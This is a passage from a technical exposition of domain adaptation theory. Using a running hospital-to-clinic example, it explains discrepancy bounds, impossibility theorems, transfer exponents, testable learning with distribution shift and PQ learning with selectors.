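$$err_P(h) \le err_Q(h) + disc(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The argument does not assume covariate shift. When a single classifier in H has zero error on both the source and target distributions, λ is 0, the loss of h is a test function, and the result is the basic inequality with multiplier 1. Otherwise, λ is the term added to the bound because the loss lies outside the test class.

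Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the discrepancy if H has a finite VC dimension d. With m records from each place, the theorem adds a sampling error of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

for a failure probability of δ. This is a worst-case figure and a large one. For thresholds, where d is 1, 10,000 records from each place and 95% confidence give a sampling error of 0.19, and reducing it to 0.01 takes nearly 6 million records. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replace the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which one can compute from the sample and which can give smaller errors.

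### Where the distance came from

The idea started in database research, though Mansour and colleagues trace the definition back to a 1996 book by Devroye and co-authors. In *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) wanted to detect when the source of a data stream changes by comparing a fixed window of old data with a sliding window of recent data. They rejected TV as "overly sensitive". In one of their examples, two distributions differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. If one distribution is uniform and the other never produces such numbers, TV is 0.1 (0.2 on their doubled scale), although the change would matter to nobody. They therefore let the user choose a collection of sets, such as intervals or rectangles, and measured the largest change in the probability of any set in it. With the sets "x is at most t", this is the Kolmogorov distance.

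In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues used the sets that the classifiers in H accept, and added the joint error to get a bound on target error. But these were the wrong sets. Suppose that half the patients at a hospital and half at a clinic smoke, and that half in each place are over 60. At the hospital the smokers are exactly the over-60s, and at the clinic they are exactly the others. H contains two rules, "smoker" and "over 60", and the patients with the disease are exactly the smokers. Each rule accepts half the patients in both places, so the 2006 distance is 0. The joint error is also 0, because "smoker" is always right. Yet "over 60" makes no errors at the hospital and is wrong about every patient at the clinic. The discrepancy distance is large here, because the two rules never disagree at the hospital and always disagree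 at the clinic. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, by Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, corrected the choice of sets.

Mansour and colleagues extended the distance, originally defined for yes-or-no classifiers, to predictors of any kind. They replace "h and h' disagree" with a loss L(h(x), h'(x)), such as the absolute difference between two predicted blood pressures. The resulting distance is called the discrepancy. For squared error and linear predictors with weights of norm at most 1, it is four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of $E_P[xx^\top] - E_Q[xx^\top]$, the difference between the two populations' second-moment matrices. In this case, no other difference between the populations affects the discrepancy.

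Their bound on target error also differs. For a loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, they bound the target loss of h by the sum of four terms:

- the target loss of the best target predictor in H;
- the average source loss between h and the best source predictor in H;
- the discrepancy;
- the average source loss between the two best predictors.

Suppose the same classifier is best on both the source and target distributions, with an error of 10% on each, and training finds it. The bound with λ then allows a target error of 10% + 20% plus the discrepancy, while the bound without λ allows 10% plus the discrepancy. Neither bound is always smaller, and the one without λ is no easier to evaluate, because it depends on the best achievable target loss, which is also unknown.

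Squared error violates the triangle inequality, so the result for that case instead compares a kernel predictor learned from the source sample with the one the same method would learn from the target sample. If the source and target share a labelling rule on the source sample, and the target rule lies in the class, then the losses of the two predictors at any point differ by at most $\kappa\sigma\sqrt{disc/r}$. Here r is the strength of the penalty on complex predictors, σ bounds how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and κ² bounds k(x, x). With κ and σ equal to 1, a discrepancy of 0.01 and r = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.32. This bound is weak, but it holds at every point, not only on average.

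*Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and Ye, 2013) instead takes the IPM over the losses themselves, as functions of both input and label. This makes λ unnecessary, but computing the distance requires target labels. The paper therefore bounds the distance by the discrepancy plus a measure of how much the two labelling rules differ.

### Two hundred stripes

Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 200 equal cells, with the source uniform on the even-numbered cells and the target uniform on the odd-numbered ones. The two distributions do not overlap, so TV is 1 and the TV bound gives no information.

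Now let H be the threshold classifiers. Two thresholds disagree exactly on the interval between them. Let D(t) be the target probability of values up to t minus the source probability. D rises from 0 to 0.01 across the first cell, which belongs to the target, falls back to 0 across the second, and repeats this pattern until t = 1. The target and source probabilities of an interval from a to b differ by D(b) − D(a), which is at most 0.01 in absolute value, so the discrepancy is 0.01.

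If one threshold labels both populations correctly, λ is 0, and a classifier with a source error of 2% has a target error of at most 3%. The target error reaches 3% when, for example, the learned threshold and the true one are five cells apart and the cells between them are odd, even, odd, even, odd. Each cell holds 1% of its population, so the two even cells give a source error of 2% and the three odd cells a target error of 3%. Dividing the interval into 2,000 cells would reduce the discrepancy to 0.001 and leave TV at 1.

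The guarantee depends on H being unable to follow the stripes. Suppose H instead contains every rule that outputs yes on at most k intervals and no elsewhere. Two such rules disagree on at most 2k intervals, and each interval adds at most 0.01 to the discrepancy. The rules reach this maximum when each picks out k odd cells that the other does not, so the discrepancy is 0.02k. A source error of 2% then guarantees a target error of at most 4% for k = 1, which includes the rules that pick out one cell, and at most 22% for k = 10. For k = 50 the discrepancy is 1.

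A class that can label every cell separately also has a discrepancy of 1, and here the bound is tight. One classifier in the class labels every even cell correctly and every odd cell wrongly, so its source error is 0 and its target error is 100%, even though another classifier in the class is right everywhere and λ is still 0. Large neural networks are much closer to this class than to thresholds, which is one reason to train them on representations in which the two domains look alike.

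### An early test on text

The 2006 paper tested its theory on part-of-speech tagging, which means marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The source was 100 tagged sentences (about 2,500 words) of financial news from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the target was biomedical abstracts from MEDLINE. To approximate the distance, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart, using 500,000 untagged words of each. If the classifier is wrong on a share e of the words, the proxy distance is 2(1 − 2e), which runs from 0 when it does no better than chance to 2 when it makes no errors.

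They compared three ways of representing a word in its context. The first used the raw features, 3 million yes-or-no values. The second projected these at random onto 200 dimensions. The third, *structural correspondence learning*, also used 200 dimensions, but chose them from how other features occur together with features common in both kinds of text.

| Representation | Training loss | Proxy distance | Tagging error on the target |
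|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The best representation had a low training loss and a low distance, as the theory suggests. But the numbers don't work as a guarantee. With raw features, the linear classifier recognised the source of about 95% of the words, which gives a distance of 0.9 after halving to the 0-to-1 scale. That distance allows nearly any error, while the actual error was about 25%. The sum of the training loss and the distance also ranks the random projection well ahead of the raw features, although the projection's tagging error was more than twice as high. Finally, the proxy is not a valid upper bound, because it comes from a trained classifier that may not be the best linear separator, which is computationally hard to find.

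Blitzer and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Amazon reviews, classifying them as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target. Their proxy for the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.336 for kitchen appliances, 0.447 for electronics, 0.715 for DVDs and 0.78 for books, and more distant sources gave higher target errors. They left out λ as unknown and presumably small, and they did not treat the bound as an estimate of the error, since the distance alone was well above one half for books and DVDs. Both experiments support using the distance to choose between sources or representations, but neither produced a number that a clinic could rely on.

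### The joint error is an assumption

The sum of the source and target errors of any classifier in H is an upper bound on λ. But measuring target error requires target labels, and a clinic with enough of them could measure its own classifier's error and would not need the theorem's bound. So in the setting the theorem is meant for, λ is always assumed.

The 2006 paper defends the assumption by arguing that in realistic problems, with a rich enough class, the labelling rule is about equally simple in both domains. That is plausible for part-of-speech tags, since a noun in a biomedical abstract is a noun for much the same reasons as in a newspaper. But a richer class raises the discrepancy, as in the stripes example. The deployer needs a class rich enough to contain one rule that works well in both domains, yet limited enough that any two of its classifiers disagree about equally often in both,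 and there may be no such class.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can avoid the assumption, even under covariate shift. One of its examples interleaves source and target points on a line, and it can be adapted to the stripes. Suppose every hospital patient is healthy. In one world every clinic patient is healthy too, and in another every clinic patient is ill. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, since no marker value occurs in both places, and in each world some threshold is perfect for the clinic. The discrepancy is 0.01 in both worlds, but λ is 0 in the first and at least 0.99 in the second. The hospital's labelled records and the clinic's unlabelled ones are the same in both, so an algorithm cannot tell the worlds apart. Whatever classifier it returns, its target errors in the two worlds add up to 100%, so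 in one of them it is wrong about at least half the clinic's patients. Overlap between the populations would not help much, because the clinic's marker values could still be too rare at the hospital to appear in its sample.

A small λ is also not enough without a small discrepancy. In the example of the smokers and the over-60s, both rules fit the hospital's data perfectly. If the disease affects smokers, the smoking rule is correct for every clinic patient, and if it affects the over-60s, the age rule is. Covariate shift holds and λ is 0 in both cases, but no algorithm can determine which rule is correct from the hospital's labelled data and the clinic's unlabelled records.

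These results still apply when the source points are reweighted. Mansour and colleagues had proposed choosing the weights that minimize the discrepancy. For thresholds on a line, this gives each source point a weight proportional to the number of target points between it and the next source point. Ben-David and colleagues show that for some pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data, reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly worsens it on the other.

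Unlabelled target samples are still worth collecting. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that the total number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target relate and with a small class that contains a perfect target classifier. In some settings, though, nearly all of these can be unlabelled target samples, and the number of source labels needed depends only on the VC dimension in the usual way.

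### Distances that depend on direction

The discrepancy is a worst case over all pairs of classifiers, including pairs that the source data have already ruled out. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example with thresholds. The source is uniform on the interval from 0 to 2, the target is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the true threshold is ½. Half the source data fall outside the target's range and the rest are spread evenly over it, so a threshold with a source error of 1% has a target error of 2%. But the discrepancy is ½, because the interval from 0 to 1 has probability ½ under the source and 1 under the target. Even with one of the two classifiers fixed at the true threshold, the discrepancy is ¼. The bound therefore never falls below 25%, although the actual target error goes to 0 as the source sample grows.

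Their alternative is the *transfer exponent*. The excess error of h is its error minus the smallest error in H. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from source to target if, for some constant C and every h in H,

$$(\text{target excess error of } h)^{\rho} \le C \cdot (\text{source excess error of } h).$$

In the example, ρ is 1 and C is 2. An exponent of 2 arises when source data are scarce near the true boundary. Suppose the true threshold is 0, the target is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the source has density 2x there. A learned threshold of t has a source error of t² and a target error of t, so a source error of 1% corresponds to a target error of 10%. If source and target are swapped, a source error of 1% corresponds to a target error of 0.01%. The discrepancy is ¼ in both directions, and TV, MMD and the Wasserstein-1 distance are also symmetric, so none of these distances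 reflects that transfer is easier in one direction.

The exponent $\rho$ also determines how useful source data are. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning (2020)* expresses this as an effective sample size. When the same classifier is best on both source and target, $n$ source labels are about as useful as $n^{1/\rho}$ target labels. With an exponent of 2, labels from 10,000 hospital patients are about as useful as labels from 100 clinic patients.

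Transfer exponents compare true errors, so a clinic without labels cannot compute them, and the main theory assumes that the best source classifier is also the best for the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe's learning methods do not require the exponent, but they give no certificate for a particular classifier. The exponent can also fail where the discrepancy works. In the stripes example, suppose the true threshold is at the left edge of a target cell and the learned one is at its right edge. The source error is 0 and the target error is 1%, so no finite exponent exists, while the discrepancy bound is exactly 1%. An earlier measure by Kpotufe and Martinet, for problems without a fixed class of classifiers, is infinite whenever the target has probability where the source has none.

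Both approaches bound a function that Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024) call the *weak modulus of transfer* in *Help Me Help You*. For each ε, it is the largest target excess error of any classifier whose source excess error is at most ε. In the examples above, it is 2ε for small ε when the source is uniform on 0 to 2, the square root of ε when the source is scarce near the boundary, at most ε + 0.01 for the stripes, and 1 for the smokers and the over-60s, even at ε = 0. *Help Me Help You* shows that many established distances cannot give a bound smaller than this modulus.

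If some classifier in H labels both populations correctly, the same idea bounds the target error using unlabelled records. Consider the members of H that disagree with the classifier being moved on a share of hospital patients no larger than its source error. Its target error is at most its largest disagreement with any of these members at the clinic, because the true rule is one of them. With a source error of 1%, this bound is 2% in the uniform example, while the discrepancy bound is 51%. Both bounds require a difficult search through H.

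### Why accurate models get poor guarantees

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, object that large models often work well on new data even when the discrepancy is far from 0, while theory based on discrepancy rarely guarantees high target accuracy. One response is to keep the distance but fix one of its two classifiers to be the deployed one. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) does this by searching for a simple "critic", such as a linear classifier, that agrees with the deployed classifier on source data and disagrees with it on target data. If no such critic exists, the target error should be low. The paper replaces λ with an explicit assumption, roughly that the true labels behave no worse than the worst critic. Fixing one classifier removes many irrelevant pairs, but not all. In the uniform example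 with a source error of about 1%, a critic with its threshold at 1 still raises the bound to about 26%, although the source labels rule out that threshold.

Another idea is to restrict the comparison to classifiers with low source error. But if the discrepancy compares actual target errors, it requires target labels. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) raises this objection to local discrepancies in general, arguing that they cannot be estimated in standard adaptation, so an algorithm cannot use the bounds.

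Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri do not use a distance between the source and target populations. They assume that a known collection of *feature maps*, which summarise records, contains at least one good map. A good map keeps all the information needed for the best source predictions, places every target point near some source point, and ensures that nearby points have the same label, whichever population they come from. The learner then classifies a target point by the labels of its nearest source neighbours in the summary. The method allows the two populations to have no records in common.

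The data a learner needs depends on which bad maps could be mistaken for good ones. Suppose the learner must choose between two features. If the wrong feature predicts badly at the source, source labels are enough to rule it out. If it predicts well there but puts target patients far from all source patients, unlabelled target records can rule it out. If it passes both checks, the learner needs target labels. The smokers and the over-60s are an example of the last case, where one labelled clinic patient is enough. The guarantees hold in the limit of large samples, and the existence of a good map is no easier to check than a small λ, so this theory is more useful for explaining why transfer works than for certifying that it will.

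### What a few target labels add

Some clinics can confirm a handful of diagnoses, which provides a few target labels. When target labels are available, Blitzer and colleagues minimise a weighted average of source and target error and use the discrepancy to choose the weights. Their approximate bound implies that, at a distance of 0.715, a learner with at least 3,130 labelled target reviews does best to ignore the source, however many source reviews there are. Hanneke and Kpotufe's 2020 analysis similarly finds that, in terms of the transfer exponent, the best achievable rate is the one a learner would get by using only the more informative of the two datasets.

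*Help Me Help You* shows that a learner can sometimes do better than this. Suppose each patient has two markers, A and B, both uniform between 0 and 1. The markers are always equal at the hospital and independent at the clinic. A patient has the disease when A exceeds ½, and H contains all thresholds on A and all thresholds on B. With data from 10,000 hospital patients, a learner can locate the threshold to within about 0.0001 but cannot tell which marker matters, and if it chooses B, its error at the clinic is 50%. With data from only 20 clinic patients, it can find a threshold on A with an error of around 5%. With both datasets, it can use the clinic patients to rule out B, because a threshold on B near ½ has only about a one in a million chance of matching all 20 diagnoses. It can then use the hospital data to set the threshold on A, which gives an error of about 0.01% at the clinic.

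The *strong modulus of transfer* describes this gain. It is the weak modulus restricted to classifiers that also have a low target error, so it ignores those that a few target labels would eliminate. Hanneke and Kpotufe show exactly when it is smaller than both the weak modulus and the error from target data alone. This happens in some problems with misleading features, like marker B. With a convex loss and a convex class, as in linear regression, the two datasets together give no better rate than the better one alone. The paper gives a procedure that keeps every classifier that both datasets leave plausible. It comes close to the best rate in both cases, so a learner does not have to know in advance which one applies. Pooling the data, or using the target labels to choose between a source-trained and a target-trained classifier, can do worse than using the better dataset alone.

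## Certifying a classifier on an unlabelled test set in reasonable time

A clinic that assumes the joint error λ is small still has to estimate the discrepancy. The VC dimension limits the number of records this takes, but not the computing time. For halfspaces, the clinic has to find the two whose rate of disagreement changes most between the hospital and the clinic. A flat boundary can split 10,000 records in 50 dimensions in about 10^136 ways, and the search is over pairs of boundaries.

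Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) point out in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that all known algorithms for this search take exponential time, even for halfspaces and decision trees. They ask for a test that either certifies one particular classifier on the clinic's records or gives no certificate, which is easier than computing the discrepancy.

In the main example, each hospital patient has d blood markers, which are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A patient has the disease when v·x > τ, where x is the list of markers, v is an unknown vector of length 1 and τ is an unknown threshold. The hospital's records include diagnoses, but the clinic's records do not and may come from any distribution.

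### Accept with a guarantee, or refuse

A learner in this model, *testable learning with distribution shift* (TDS learning), receives labelled source records and unlabelled target records. It either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

- **Soundness.** If the learner accepts, its classifier has target error at most ε.
- **Completeness.** If the target records have the same distribution as the source records, the learner accepts.

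Each condition is trivial to satisfy alone, since a learner that always refuses is sound and one that always accepts is complete. Together they require the learner to detect harmful shifts, with no assumption about the target records. Completeness is a weak guarantee because it covers only a clinic whose records have exactly the hospital's distribution. A learner may therefore refuse a clinic whose patients differ in some harmless way.

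The soundness guarantee as stated assumes that one classifier in the class labels both populations without error. Otherwise λ is positive, and the guarantee becomes a constant times λ, plus ε. No learner can guarantee better than a constant times λ, because it cannot see the clinic's diagnoses. If the clinic's records match the hospital's but every diagnosis is reversed, the learner must still accept. As in the discrepancy bound, we have to assume that λ is small.

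### Matching moments

A *moment* is the average of a product of powers of the markers, such as the average of x₁²x₃. Its *degree* is the sum of the exponents. The general algorithm of Klivans and colleagues has a parameter k and four steps.

1. Compute every moment of degree at most 2k from the clinic's records.
2. Reject if any of them differs from the Gaussian value by more than a small tolerance.
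3. Otherwise, code the hospital's diagnoses as +1 (ill) and −1 (healthy), and find the polynomial p of degree at most k that fits them best in squared error.
4. Accept, and output the rule "ill when p(x) is positive".

Steps 1 and 2 estimate an IPM whose test functions are monomials. A polynomial's averages under the two distributions differ by at most this IPM times the sum of the absolute values of the polynomial's non-constant coefficients. So if the moments match closely, every polynomial of degree 2k with moderate coefficients has nearly the same average under both distributions.

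A yes-or-no rule is not a polynomial, so its multiplier in this IPM can be infinite. The remedy resembles the ramp that stood in for a step when the Wasserstein-1 distance had to bound the Kolmogorov distance. *Sandwiching polynomials* for a rule f are two polynomials of degree at most k, one never above f and the other never below it:

$$p_{down}(x) \le f(x) \le p_{up}(x) \quad \text{for every } x, \qquad E_Q[(p_{up} - p_{down})^2] \le \varepsilon.$$

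The inequality on the left must hold at every point, including points where no hospital patient falls, but the closeness on the right is needed only on average over hospital patients.

If every rule in the class has such a pair, the proof of soundness is short. Let f be the true rule. Since f lies between the two polynomials,

$$E_P[(p - f)^2] \le 2E_P[(p - p_{down})^2] + 2E_P[(p_{up} - p_{down})^2].$$

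The squared difference of two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree 2k, so the matched moments ensure that exchanging P and Q on the right-hand side adds only a small error. At the hospital, the second average is at most ε by assumption. The first is at most 4ε, because p fits the diagnoses at least as well as p_down does, and p_down is within ε of f on average. The right-hand side is therefore at most about 10ε. Wherever p has the wrong sign, p and f differ by at least 1, so the clinic's error is also at most about 10ε. Choosing a small enough ε brings this down to any target.

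TV never enters the argument. The two populations may have no patient in common, provided that the averages of low-degree polynomials agree.

### Fifty markers and no ill patients

Suppose there are 50 markers and all 10,000 of the hospital's labelled patients are healthy. With 95% confidence, at most 3 in 10,000 hospital patients are ill. Since v·x has a standard normal distribution at the hospital for every v, this bound means τ must be at least 3.43. The best-fitting polynomial is the constant −1, so the algorithm classifies everybody as healthy.

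The rule that calls every patient healthy is wrong exactly when v·x > τ. Its loss always lies between the polynomials 0 and (v·x)⁴/τ⁴. The fourth moment of a standard normal variable is 3, so the upper polynomial averages at most 3/3.43⁴ = 2.2% at the hospital. If the clinic's moments up to degree 4 equal the Gaussian ones, the same bound holds there for every direction v. At most 2.2% of the clinic's patients are then ill, and the bound does not require learning v.

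The clinic's population can differ greatly from the hospital's and still pass the test. If each of the clinic's markers independently takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, all moments up to degree 5 match the Gaussian ones. The total variation distance between the two populations is nevertheless 1, because a Gaussian gives probability 0 to any finite set of points. But if 10% of the clinic's patients have a first marker of 5, that marker's fourth moment is at least 62.5, compared with 3 for the Gaussian, and the test rejects.

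This approach requires estimating many moments precisely. Fifty markers have about 316,000 moments of degree at most 4. Going up to degree 8 would lower the bound from 2.2% to 0.55%, but would require 1.9 billion moments. The multiplier of (v·x)⁴ can be as high as 2,500, so an error of 0.001 in every moment raises the bound from 2.2% to 4.0%. Measuring the fourth moment of one marker that precisely takes about 100 million records.

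### Patients near the boundary

When the hospital has patients of both kinds, the learner can estimate the boundary and check how many clinic patients lie close to it. Klivans and colleagues call the region of doubt the *disagreement region*, meaning the set of points on which two classifiers that both fit the source data well can give different answers.

Suppose the true halfspace passes through the origin (τ = 0) and the hospital's data show that its direction v satisfies ‖v − w‖ ≤ 0.01 for an estimate w. Then v·x and w·x differ by at most 0.01‖x‖ for any patient x, so the estimated rule is certain to be right about every patient with |w·x| > 0.01‖x‖. The other patients lie in a narrow region around the boundary, and the learner accepts if that region contains few enough of the clinic's records.

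The check requires no comparison with the hospital and is valid for any distribution, because the reasoning holds for each patient separately. A clinic whose patients are all far from the boundary passes, however unusual they are in other ways. The certificate is conservative. In 50 dimensions, a Gaussian patient's list of markers has length about 7, so the strip extends 0.07 on either side of the boundary and contains 5.6% of a Gaussian population, although the actual error is only 0.3%. To certify 1%, the hospital must estimate the direction about six times more precisely, which requires more labelled patients but only polynomial time.

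The method breaks down when τ is large. Suppose τ is √d, about 7.1 for 50 markers. Rules with directions v and −v then differ on about one hospital patient in a trillion, so no realistic sample can separate them, and the same is true of every other direction. The disagreement region therefore contains every patient whose marker vector has length greater than √d, which is about half of the hospital's patients.

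Klivans and colleagues therefore split the problem into two cases. If one diagnosis is extremely rare at the hospital, the learner predicts the common one for everybody and certifies that the rare region stays rare, as in the example with no ill patients. Moments of degree about log(1/ε) are enough for this. If both diagnoses occur often enough, the average of label times markers across the hospital's patients points in the direction v, and the learner can estimate the boundary precisely enough to use the strip.

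### Running times

In the table, "label noise" means λ may be positive. O(·) and Ω(·) hide constant factors in upper and lower bounds, and a tilde hides logarithmic factors too. "Uniform bits" are independent yes-or-no features with both values equally likely, and *log-concave* distributions are a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian.

| Class of rules | Source records | Label noise | Cost |
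|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave, standardised | Yes | polynomial in d/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | No | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | Yes | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of l halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | Yes | d^Õ(l⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees with s nodes | Uniform bits | Yes | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | No | at least 2^Ω(d) |
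| Monotone functions | Uniform bits | No | at least 2^Ω(d) |

Noise makes certifying a halfspace take much more computation because the algorithm can no longer rely on finding the true boundary. Polynomials that sandwich a halfspace to accuracy ε need a degree of about 1/ε², which is around 100 at ε = 0.1 and impractical with 50 markers. For halfspaces through the origin, Klivans and colleagues avoid the high degree with an existing polynomial-time test, which certifies that every halfspace at a small angle to the learned one disagrees with it on a proportionally small share of the clinic's records. One version accepts any clinic whose records have a standardised log-concave distribution, which is more permissive than completeness requires.

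The last two rows are lower bounds on the number of records, so faster computers would not help. For ε up to 0.1 and large d, a learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) records from one of the two places, which is about 10^12 for d = 1,000. Without a shift, both classes can be learned to a fixed accuracy in roughly 2^√d time.

An argument for convex sets shows where the difficulty comes from. Let S be a huge set of points drawn from a Gaussian in high dimension d. Each point lies about √d from the origin, and any two are nearly perpendicular, so one flat cut can remove any chosen point without removing the rest of S. Each cut also removes only an exponentially small share of the Gaussian population. Cutting off a random half of S therefore leaves a convex set that contains nearly every hospital patient, so the hospital's labels are all the same. Suppose the clinic's patients are uniform on S. A learner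 with far fewer than √|S| clinic records sees no repeats, so it cannot tell them from Gaussian records and has to accept. But half of the clinic's patients lie outside the convex set, and the learner cannot tell which half from its data.

### Comparing only with plausible alternatives

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, build their tests around a *localized discrepancy*. It fixes the deployed classifier h, as the search for a critic does, but compares it only with the classifiers in a chosen neighbourhood N(h):

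$$disc_{h,N}(Q,P) = \sup_{f \in N(h)} \big(P(h \ne f) - Q(h \ne f)\big).$$

If the neighbourhood contains the classifier that attains the joint error λ, the earlier three-step proof applies unchanged and shows that the target error of h is at most the sum of its source error, λ and this quantity.

The earlier bound that considered only classifiers within the source error of h used this kind of neighbourhood. In the example with a source uniform on 0 to 2 and a target uniform on 0 to 1, that bound was 2%, which is the true target error. Allowing every alternative classifier raised it to about 26%.

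A small neighbourhood makes testing easier but training harder, because training must guarantee that the neighbourhood contains the true rule. Chandrasekaran and colleagues work out three choices of neighbourhood.

**The whole class.** Here training has nothing extra to prove. With labels ±1, the share of clinic patients on whom h and f disagree is (1 − E_P[h·f])/2, so an upper bound on disagreement needs a lower bound on E_P[h·f]. If p_up and p_down sandwich f, then

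$$E_P[h \cdot f] \ge E_P[h \cdot p_{up}] - E_P[p_{up} - p_{down}].$$

The right-hand side consists of averages of low-degree products of markers, some of them multiplied by h(x). The tester compares each average with its value at the hospital. If they match, the right-hand side is nearly the same in both places, and the disagreement can rise by at most about the average gap between the sandwiching polynomials.

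Unlike plain moment matching, this method needs the polynomials to have only a small average gap, rather than a small average squared gap. It therefore also covers constant-depth circuits, a class of simple logical formulas for which the older method was exponentially slower or gave no guarantee. The classifier h can be any function, including a neural network, because the class restricts only the rule that h is compared with. The new bound on the target error, λ plus the source error of h plus ε, is also much tighter than the older bound of 32λ + ε, which is vacuous once λ exceeds about 3%.

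Suppose the true rule is a convex set that depends on only k unknown combinations of the d markers, and training can approximately locate those combinations. The tester then divides the k-dimensional space they define into a grid and rejects if any cell holds far more of the clinic's patients than expected under the Gaussian. The running time is polynomial in d and exponential only in k, so the method avoids the lower bound for general convex sets.

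The neighbourhood of rules that nearly agree with h at the hospital works for intersections of k halfspaces in which neither the inside nor the outside is too rare among hospital patients. The proof uses the fact that, for such sets, every point has many points with the same label nearby. If h is wrong about a patient who is neither far from the origin nor close to the boundary of h, it must also be wrong about a patch of similar patients, which would show up in its error at the hospital. So the tester only has to count how many clinic patients are near the boundary of h and check that few are far from the origin. This takes time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε.

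These weaker requirements let the tester accept many clinics that look nothing like the hospital. With high probability, it accepts any population in which every combination v·x has a bounded fourth moment and a bounded density. Such populations can have several separate clusters or heavy tails. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the learners *universal* and note that no efficient algorithm is known for learning halfspaces with noise directly on data of this kind. The shift causes no difficulty here because learning, the hard step, uses the hospital's well-behaved data.

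Training and testing are also separate steps, so a company can do the heavy computation during training and leave each clinic a fast test. But the fast test needs a very accurate classifier. Training time grows exponentially with k⁵/ε, and the guarantee holds only if the joint error is exponentially small in k/ε. The slower test based on sandwiching polynomials allows a joint error of about ε.

### Refusing single patients

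Rejecting the clinic's whole population is crude if most of its patients resemble the hospital's. In *PQ learning*, a model that Goldwasser and co-authors introduced in 2020, the learner outputs a classifier h and a *selector*, which decides for each patient whether to use h. The selector may refuse any number of clinic patients, but at most a share ε of hospital patients. At most a share ε of all clinic patients may be both accepted by the selector and misclassified by h.

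A PQ learner is easy to turn into a TDS learner. The TDS learner runs the selector on the clinic's records and rejects the population if the selector refuses many of them. If the clinic's patients come from the same distribution as the hospital's, the selector refuses at most about an ε fraction of the records, so completeness holds.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove the converse for learners that work with any source distribution. Given a TDS learner that can only accept or reject whole populations, they build a selector that accepts or rejects individual patients, in polynomial time. Both models here assume that some rule in the class labels everybody correctly.

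If the TDS learner accepts the clinic's records, its classifier is already good enough and the selector can accept every record. If it rejects them, it can distinguish m clinic records from m hospital records, and we have to turn this into a test for a single record.

Suppose the learner accepts m hospital records at least 99% of the time, but at most 98% of the time once they have all been replaced, one by one, with clinic records. The acceptance rate falls by at least one percentage point over m replacements, so some replacement lowers it by at least 0.01/m. If we fix the other m − 1 records at suitable values, the learner's answer depends only on the remaining record, and it accepts a hospital record slightly more often than a clinic record. The learner can therefore be used as a classifier that tells the two populations apart slightly better than guessing.

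*Boosting* is the standard way to combine many weak classifiers into a strong one. The usual methods reweight the data after each round, which fails here because the learner may accept the reweighted records at some round. It then stops distinguishing them and outputs a diagnostic classifier that is accurate for a reweighted version of the clinic rather than the real one.

The 2026 proof sorts the records instead of reweighting them. Each record passes down a network of nodes, and at each node a weak classifier, built from the records that arrive there, sends it left or right. Hospital records drift to the right and clinic records to the left. Because each step has an advantage of only about 1/m, it takes on the order of m² log(1/ε) levels for the drift to overcome chance. A path can end in one of three ways:

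- The TDS learner accepts the two groups of records that reach a node. Its classifier is then accurate for clinic patients who arrive there, and the selector accepts them.
- One population almost never reaches the node. If hospital patients are the missing ones, the selector refuses, which costs the hospital almost nothing. If clinic patients are missing, it accepts with an arbitrary prediction, which costs the clinic almost nothing.
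- The record reaches the bottom. The selector refuses on the left side and accepts on the right.

Every patient ends at exactly one node, so the total error is the sum of the separate classifiers' errors, weighted by how many clinic patients arrive at each, and it stays of order ε. The construction is useful for what it rules out, but it is impractical as it stands, because a learner that uses 10,000 records would need more than 100 million levels.

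PQ learning of halfspaces from an arbitrary source distribution is known to be at least as hard as learning an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces from ordinary labelled data. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for that problem even with two halfspaces, and standard cryptographic assumptions imply that none exists for a large number of them. By the equivalence, TDS learning of halfspaces is also hard, even if we require a gap between the two labels. So the Gaussian assumption in the earlier results, or something like it, is necessary. The equivalence does not show that the Gaussian case is hard, because the construction runs the learner on the hospital patients who reach a given node, and these no longer follow a Gaussian distribution.

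The difficulty disappears if the learner can choose records and ask for their correct labels before it sees the clinic's data. For halfspaces through the origin, it asks for the labels of random Gaussian points, and the average of label times point gives the direction v. The learner can then be certain of the label of every patient well away from the boundary. Rescaling the data ensures that a reasonable share of the hospital's patients are that far away. The learner sets those aside, rescales the rest and repeats, until only a share ε remains for the selector to refuse. The procedure takes polynomial time and assumes nothing about either population. Because a doctor cannot diagnose an invented patient, the method suits cases where a simulator or a slow exact computation supplies the labels.

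### Imitating the diagnoses

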